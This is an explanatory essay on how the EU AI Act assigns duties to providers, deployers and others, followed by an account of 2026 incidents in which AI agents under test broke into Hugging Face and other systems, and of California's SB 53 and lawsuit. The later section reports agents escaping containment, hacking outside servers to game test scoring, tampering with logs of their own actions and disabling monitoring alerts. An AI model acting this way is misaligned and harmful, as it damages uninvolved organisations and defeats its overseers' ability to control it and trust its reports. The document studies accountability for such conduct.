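A Canadian firm that sells a hiring tool in the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. A Dutch company that first brings the tool into the EU is the importer, and a French company that resells it is a distributor. If the Canadian firm never assessed the tool, the Dutch company must not sell it. If the Dutch company sells it anyway, it has broken a duty of its own.

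Writers on AI often use "provider" and "deployer" more loosely than the Act does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes a firm that adapts a model for a specific use as a deployer. Under the Act, such a firm is a provider if it sells the adapted product under its own name, and has many more duties than a deployer.

### Human oversight

The Asilomar principle on human control leaves open which humans should decide what to delegate to AI. The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must work out what oversight the system needs, build in what is technically feasible and identify any measures the deployer should take. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand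 its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Wang notes that the deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources to do this.

The provider of a hiring tool might add a screen that explains each applicant's ranking and a button for changing it. A hospital that uses the tool might appoint a personnel officer who can shortlist someone the tool ranked last. If there is no way to change a ranking, the provider is at fault. If the button works but the officer's manager has forbidden her to use it, the hospital is at fault for denying her the authority.

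Unlike many calls for human oversight, the Act covers who reviews the output, on what evidence and with what authority, but in little detail. For example, it doesn't limit how many applications one person may review in an hour. A regulator could argue that an officer with ten seconds for each applicant lacks the support she needs, but the hospital could dispute that.

### A hospital that buys a recruitment tool

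Suppose a developer trains a language model. A software firm adapts it to read CVs and rank applicants for nursing jobs, then sells the tool under its own name to a public hospital. The tool is high-risk because the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk purpose. Under the draft guidelines, such a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, as long as it materially influences that decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

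As the provider of a general-purpose model, the developer must give the software firm documentation on what the model can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The software firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has the longest list of duties. It must look for ways the tool could harm applicants, test it, write the instructions and register it in an EU database. It must also check whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. For recruitment tools, the firm does this check itself, with no outside body involved, so a careless firm could approve a tool that doesn't meet the requirements.

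The hospital is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, appoint the officer, watch for problems and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Because it is a public body, Article 27 also requires it to assess how the tool might affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

A rejected applicant can ask the hospital to explain the tool's role in its decision (Article 86) and can complain to a national authority (Article 85). She is therefore in a stronger position than the North Carolina resident, who had no enforceable right.

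If the tool marks down nurses who took time off to raise children, the developer, the software firm or the hospital could be at fault. The software firm should have tested for this kind of bias. If it did, and warned customers not to let the tool score gaps in employment, a hospital that ignored the warning is at fault. If the developer knew that its model had this bias and left it out of the documentation, it failed in its duty to the software firm. Someone still has to investigate, but each company has documents that an authority can demand.

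### When the hospital becomes the provider

If the hospital puts its own name on the tool and changes nothing else, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the duties in Article 16, even if it has never seen the code. A contract can allocate these duties differently when the only change is the name. The hospital also remains a deployer because it still uses the tool.

The software firm is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate with the hospital. Since the 2026 amendments, this duty has included giving the hospital enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the tool can fail, and providing access for testing.

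The hospital can also become the provider by making a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan for in its conformity assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then starts using the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the original assessment had not anticipated them. A hospital that did the same would become the tool's new provider and have to assess it. It would also have to tell the affected staff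 before using the tool on them.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer could change who gets hired by using the tool for all its jobs instead of only entry-level ones, retraining it on the past year's applications, or using the vendor's own settings to lower the score needed to be shortlisted.

Whether a hospital becomes the provider when it changes a hiring tool depends partly on the scope of the original provider's assessment. If the software firm assessed the tool for every hospital job and a wide range of shortlisting scores, the hospital could probably change the jobs and the score without becoming the provider. If the firm assessed it only for nursing jobs at one fixed score, the same changes would be more likely to make the hospital the provider. Schnurr calls the scope a strategic choice for providers because it affects who has to pay for a new assessment. A hospital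 should ask to see the scope before it buys the tool.

Some deployers may try to change a system without the change counting as a substantial modification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer could change a model's behaviour with written instructions instead of further training, and then argue that the modification wasn't substantial, even if the effect was the same. That argument looks weak when the effect is large, because the definition concerns compliance and purpose and doesn't mention technique. But the authority would have to show what effect the instructions had.

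Article 25 also covers systems that were not originally high-risk. If the hospital licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a CV filter on it, it changes the assistant's purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear if personnel staff only ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees, and then rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The paper was supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which could have to help those new providers. The concern is still reasonable, because a personnel officer who pastes in a CV has not obviously built anything.

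### Changing a general-purpose model

A firm that adapts a model could also become the provider of the model itself. The Act does not specify when this happens, so the European Commission (2025) proposed a test in its guidelines. The firm becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training's computing power as an indication of such a change.

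Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced, so this one would normally count as having systemic risk. The threshold for the software firm to become the model's provider is a third of the developer's total, or 10²⁵ FLOP. If the firm used 10²¹ FLOP to adapt the model to recruitment, it used one ten-thousandth of that amount, so it is the provider of the recruitment tool but not of the model.

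Oddly, a software firm can become a provider because the developer kept its figure secret. If the firm can't be expected to know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the total with 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ would then become a provider, but would not have if the developer had published its figure.

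A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm also takes on the duties for such models, including notifying the European Commission. The Commission wrote that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and that it may change its approach as the technology develops. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission adds that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

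Computing power is also a poor measure of some important changes. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) considers people who build a "harness", software that surrounds a model and might let it carry out a cyberattack. Building a harness uses no training compute, so its builder can never reach the threshold. The builder may still be the provider of an AI system, but that role has few duties unless the system is high-risk.

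### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the duties on AI systems. The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. In the recruitment example, the software firm and the hospital therefore answer to a national authority, and the developer answers to the Commission.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a prohibited purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
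| Breaking the duties of a provider, representative, importer, distributor or deployer | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for failing to document its model. For breaches of the duties on AI systems, the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower amount, so a software firm with a turnover of €10 million could face a fine of up to €300,000. The public hospital may not face a fine, since each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

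The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce the model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. It could use these powers in any investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

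The 2026 amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. If the developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while the national authority would still supervise the hospital. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, examine its records and question its staff. If the company ignores an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover.

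Splitting enforcement this way could leave each authority waiting for the other. The amendments partly address this. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it will not, though it faces no penalty if its reasons are poor.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

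The postponement also exempts more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Later copies of the same model are exempt too. If the software firm starts selling its tool in November 2027, a private hospital could buy an unchanged copy in 2029, and neither would have the high-risk duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives firms a reason to release early and update cautiously.

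The amendments also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must write the new safety requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

Another duty nearly moved from companies to governments. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have required the Commission and national governments only to encourage companies to do this. The change would have replaced the mandatory duty on organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

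The final law kept the duty on companies but weakened it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission and national governments must now help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the new wording in *AI literacy* to explain that the duty lies with providers and deployers.

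This matters for a hospital whose personnel staff don't understand the rankings they rely on. Under the old wording, their confusion was evidence that the hospital had not done enough. Under the new wording, the hospital can cite a course it offered. Under the proposal, Article 4 would not have required the hospital to offer one, and it would have been very hard to show that a government had failed to "encourage" it to do so. From December 2027, Article 26 will still require the hospital to give proper training to the people who oversee high-risk systems.

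Legislators also added some duties. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This prohibition differs by role. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material.

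### Overlapping roles and missing ones

One complaint about the Act is that its roles overlap. The Act handles simpler cases well, such as a hospital that is both a deployer and a provider, because an organisation with two roles has the duties of both. But *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the unclear boundary between a model and a system leaves it uncertain who becomes a provider after a change.

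The Act deals less well with several systems that work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to alert nurses after the operation. The provider of the first system then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had planned for the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the alert system, which nobody has changed, was calibrated to the old estimates and may now miss a patient who is getting worse.

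Each provider must monitor its own system after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and the hospital must monitor how it uses all the systems. Nobody has a specific duty to test the combination after an update. The hospital seems the best candidate for that duty, since it connected the systems and may be the only party that knows they are connected. But it would need the first provider to announce the update in advance.

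The Act's roles are also harder to assign when an AI agent takes on a use that no one chose. For example, an assistant with access to a hospital's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task. Article 25 covers people who change a system's purpose, and Schnurr considers it poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The hospital is at least the deployer, because it uses the assistant under its authority, but the Act does not yet make clear who would be responsible for the conformity assessment.

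### Open-source and research exemptions

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems. A company that offers a free, open-source recruitment tool as part of its business therefore has the same duties as one that charges for it.

Providers of open general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk or if they charge for it. The Commission also treats some indirect ways of making money as charging, such as showing advertisements to people who use the model on the provider's site.

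This leaves a gap for the software firm if it builds its tool on a smaller open model. The firm needs to know how the model fails, but the Act exempts the model's provider from the duty to tell it, on the reasoning that anyone can inspect an open model. Inspection helps a firm with good engineers, but published weights don't reveal which tests the developer ran or what it found. The firm is still responsible for its tool. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* points to a similar rule in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which a manufacturer that builds open-source software into a product must check that software with due diligence and can't pass all the responsibility back to its developers.

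The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions. The software firm can therefore try its tool on invented CVs without following the Act, but it must follow the rules for real-world tests once it tries the tool on the hospital's actual applicants. Even if a company only uses a general-purpose model internally, the Commission treats the model as being on the market if the work is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

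A model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, even if it is very capable. It is also unclear whether the Act covers some ordinary cases. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, reports that stakeholders have asked how the exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and product development.

### Information that only providers hold

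Small deployers depend on companies that know much more about the system than they do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that others discovered earlier in the supply chain. If nobody tells a hospital about a fault, for example, its staff may not know to watch for it.

The Act requires the model developer to inform the software firm, and the software firm to give the hospital instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Since the 2026 amendments, a company that breaks this duty, or the duty to help a new provider, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the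 duty to help a new provider as a partial answer to the problem.

Written agreements are harder to arrange for a product with many components, because its provider may not be able to identify all the suppliers, let alone sign contracts with them, as CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns. CERRE, the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, suggests that each company should deal with its direct suppliers and that the most sensitive information should go only to regulators. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. These would help a small firm negotiate with a very large one.

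A more serious weakness is that a company has no duty to help a new provider if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Suppose a general-purpose assistant comes with that condition, and a small clinic ignores it and builds a CV filter. The clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16, and the company that made the assistant doesn't have to give it documentation or access for testing. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used for hiring. But any company can add the condition to its terms of service in one sentence, and a clinic that hasn't read those terms may find out only when it asks for the documents.

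## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and California's law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By then OpenAI had made promises at the White House and in Seoul, published its own safety policy and become subject to a new California law. The break-in shows how much the promises, the policy and the law required of the company when something went wrong.

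### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with each other, but they found ways around both restrictions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and identified 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

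The agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The others let them run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often joined the break-in to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

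| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident. It later rebuilds the affected software, and the tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents carry out the main intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
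| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI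 model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Four advocacy groups have since described further cases in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), citing news reports. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and entered an Australian government health database. Anthropic's agents allegedly sent the Philadelphia police a false report and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

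OpenAI accepted much of the blame. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", that it had not applied the safeguards on its public models to these tests, and that it had responded poorly to early warning signs. It also called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world, which is true but spreads the responsibility more widely. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to its own configuration error and partly to the models' conduct. Anthropic must act on both causes, because it also trained the models.

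### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, six months before the attack. Like the EU's AI Act, it assigns duties by role, but it has only two main roles, and both are kinds of developer.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an enormous model and little revenue would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

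| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new frontier model | Every frontier developer. Large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers | Every frontier developer |
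| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers |
| Regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large frontier developers |

The framework resembles the policies that companies promised in Seoul. In it, the developer explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. As in Seoul, the company writes the framework itself, but California's *SB 53* requires it by law. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

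A company must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering it.

Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

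The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models would be at least 3 per cent. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

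Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its framework but can't enforce the framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the new law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group could publicise its complaint, but only the attorney general could take OpenAI to court.

A federal law could override all of this. Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before Newsom signed SB 53, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. Two months later, some members tried again through the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose the attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A comprehensive federal bill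 was still before Congress in mid-November 2026.

### The duty to prevent the break-in

It is unusually easy to say who should have prevented this attack. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test and ran the computers, so, unlike with the bank's chatbot, no separate deployer or user shared the duty. The agents got out through a flaw in another company's software and got into Hugging Face through flaws in its servers, but neither company had any say in whether the test went ahead.

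The Asilomar principle that AI systems "should be safe and secure" names no responsible party. The OECD's phrase "according to their respective roles" assigns responsibility more clearly here than it usually does, because one company held all the relevant roles.

OpenAI's White House pledge of 2023 named the company but covered a different act. It promised to test its models for dangers such as hacking, and that is what it was doing when the agents escaped. None of the eight commitments was about keeping the tests themselves contained. (The accord of September 2026 has a clause on unintended hacking, but the companies signed it after the attack.)

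Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides whether to release a model. The main model involved in the break-ins was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so that decision never arose. In August, OpenAI announced changes that included clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that its staff had not always known who could do so.

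A pledge or law that names OpenAI still leaves the company to assign the work internally. The team that saw an agent misbehaving in May understood something the people handling the July outage did not. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to the leaders" responsible for the July response. They fixed what looked like a security and reliability problem, and the tests resumed. These employees resemble the hospital manager and the software firm in the invented example, except that they all worked for one company.

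The New York Times reported that executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the hacking. If so, the failure was worse, because people with the authority to act had been told of a problem. The two accounts may concern different warnings, so both could be accurate. Under SB 53, a safety employee whose warning was not acted on could have taken it to the attorney general. But the law might not have protected an employee who reported sloppy testing unless the employee reasonably believed that the testing could lead to a catastrophe or violated the act.

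OpenAI has a fair argument for removing some safeguards during the test. A model that refuses to hack will score badly, and the company will then underestimate what a criminal could do with a version that doesn't refuse. But this argument doesn't justify leaving out monitoring. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but didn't use it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

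SB 53 is of limited help because the framework it requires only has to address catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that. California could reply that the definition concerns the risk rather than the outcome, and that agents able to do this to Hugging Face might have done it to a hospital. A court would then have to look at what OpenAI promised in its framework and whether the company did it.

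### The duty to report it

In 2023 OpenAI promised to tell governments and other companies about risks, without a deadline. SB 53 has a deadline, but it's unclear whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident. The act lists four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
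- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, so only the last, which concerns deception, could plausibly apply. The agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the scoring system. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, not deception. There is therefore a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the incident. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

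The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are confidential. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. These may show how companies are interpreting the definition, but probably not what OpenAI did.

A later discovery fits the definition more closely. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This happened outside any evaluation, but the company would have had a duty to report it only if the agents used deception and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

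OpenAI told the public about the July attack within about a day of connecting it to its own agents, much faster than the statute requires. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and let METR and Redwood publish their own findings, although it limited their study to 7–13 July. Because the disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could decide what to leave out. Forlini points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which would help an outsider judge how foreseeable the attack was.

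State officials wanted more information from OpenAI. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, according to Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand from 15 states. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may have been minor, but the state can't tell without a full list.

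### The duty to tell the victim

If a developer's model attacks another organisation, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell that organisation. The developer's report goes to the state, which has no duty to pass it on. Data breach laws don't require the developer to tell it either, since they generally make the organisation that held the data, in this case Hugging Face, notify the people affected. Legislators presumably expected intruders to be criminals who would not come forward.

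The 2023 pledge to share information with other companies comes closest to requiring OpenAI to notify Hugging Face, but it concerned risks in general. OpenAI's decision to do so was therefore largely voluntary, at least under the texts that deal specifically with AI.

It was also late. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, it was asking about its own data, and it could not have told Hugging Face that its models were behind the attack because it did not yet know.

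California and OpenAI now disagree about how OpenAI found out. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, and its later account traces the discovery to the alert of 19 July. The disagreement matters because a company can warn a victim only if it is watching its own agents. A law requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have made no difference in the week after the attack, because OpenAI had not yet discovered anything.

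Hugging Face's security team noticed the break-in there. OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests, using login details that other people had accidentally exposed. The owners of those accounts may not have known. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly, but no AI rule or principle set a deadline for this or made anyone responsible for checking that it happened.

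### The duty to repair the harm

None of the principles, pledges or policies required OpenAI to repair the damage, and neither does SB 53. Any penalty under the act would go to the state. Hugging Face could try to sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence, but it would have to prove its losses.

Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" and thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. His remark doesn't rule out a negligence claim, which wouldn't require malice. But Hugging Face works with OpenAI and may prefer a good relationship to a lawsuit.

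Even so, OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate, gave it access to a programme that provides advanced models for cyber defence, and told the makers of the flawed software about the weaknesses. It also restricted access to the research model, paused some training and moved staff to security work. Neither of its public accounts mentions paying Hugging Face for the time its staff spent responding to the attack. A smaller victim with no use for advanced cyber models might have needed money much more.

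Every organisation with an internet connection, not only Hugging Face, has an interest in whether OpenAI's repairs keep the next test contained. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule specifies who should act, what they should do and how soon, which most of the public promises do not, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

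### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to take some of these decisions away from OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, both much older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself.

One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The allegation resembles the deception cases that the Federal Trade Commission could bring over a false safety claim.

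The other is the law of public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers many people at once, such as a factory that pollutes a town's water, and officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to stop it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. This argument doesn't depend on any promise by OpenAI, but it will probably be harder to win because the state must persuade a judge that a series of software tests is a continuing danger to the public.

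Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The older laws suit that purpose better than SB 53, which offers only a civil penalty. They also let the state avoid arguing about whether the July attack met the definition of a critical safety incident. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would breach SB 53 if those policies included its published framework.

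The complaint says that AI companies, "like any business," "bear the responsibility" of developing their models safely. This closely resembles a sentence in the accord the companies had signed seven weeks earlier, which stated the responsibility as a belief, with no one to enforce it. Because the complaint is part of a lawsuit, OpenAI has to respond to it, and a judge can decide what that responsibility required of the company in July.

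OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously, had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, and would keep working with Bonta's office. He has some grounds to complain of unfairness, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents too. But the point could backfire as a legal defence, because if every lab knew that its models might do this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

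*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta telling reporters that companies must not build or test anything dangerous "without proper safeguards". Much of the case will depend on what counts as "proper". No statute lists the safeguards a company needs when it tests a model that can hack, so the court would have to determine them after the event, partly from what OpenAI had said it would do. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

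Four days before Bonta sued, the four advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI is being singled out. But unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, which may be hard for public-interest groups whose own computers were never attacked.

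### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It has much stronger powers than California has under SB 53. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority, as The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

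The argument is strongest for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release it and was still testing it, so the company could claim the exemptions for both scientific research and testing before release.

The Commission could argue that the exemption for testing doesn't apply, because it excludes tests in real-world conditions and OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face's real servers. However, the AI Act describes real-world testing as something a company sets out to do outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI was trying to run a laboratory test but failed to contain it. It would be strange if a company escaped the rules because its containment was bad, but the wording could allow that.

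The case for applying the AI Act is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. OpenAI's statement of 21 July contrasts it with a "pre-release model", which suggests that it was already on sale. If it was on the EU market and posed systemic risk, OpenAI had to meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. OpenAI could argue that the test was separate research, using a version without the usual safeguards. The Commission could reply that the duties apply to the model even when its provider switches the safeguards off.

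Timing may cause another dispute. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, although the duties had already applied to new models for a year.

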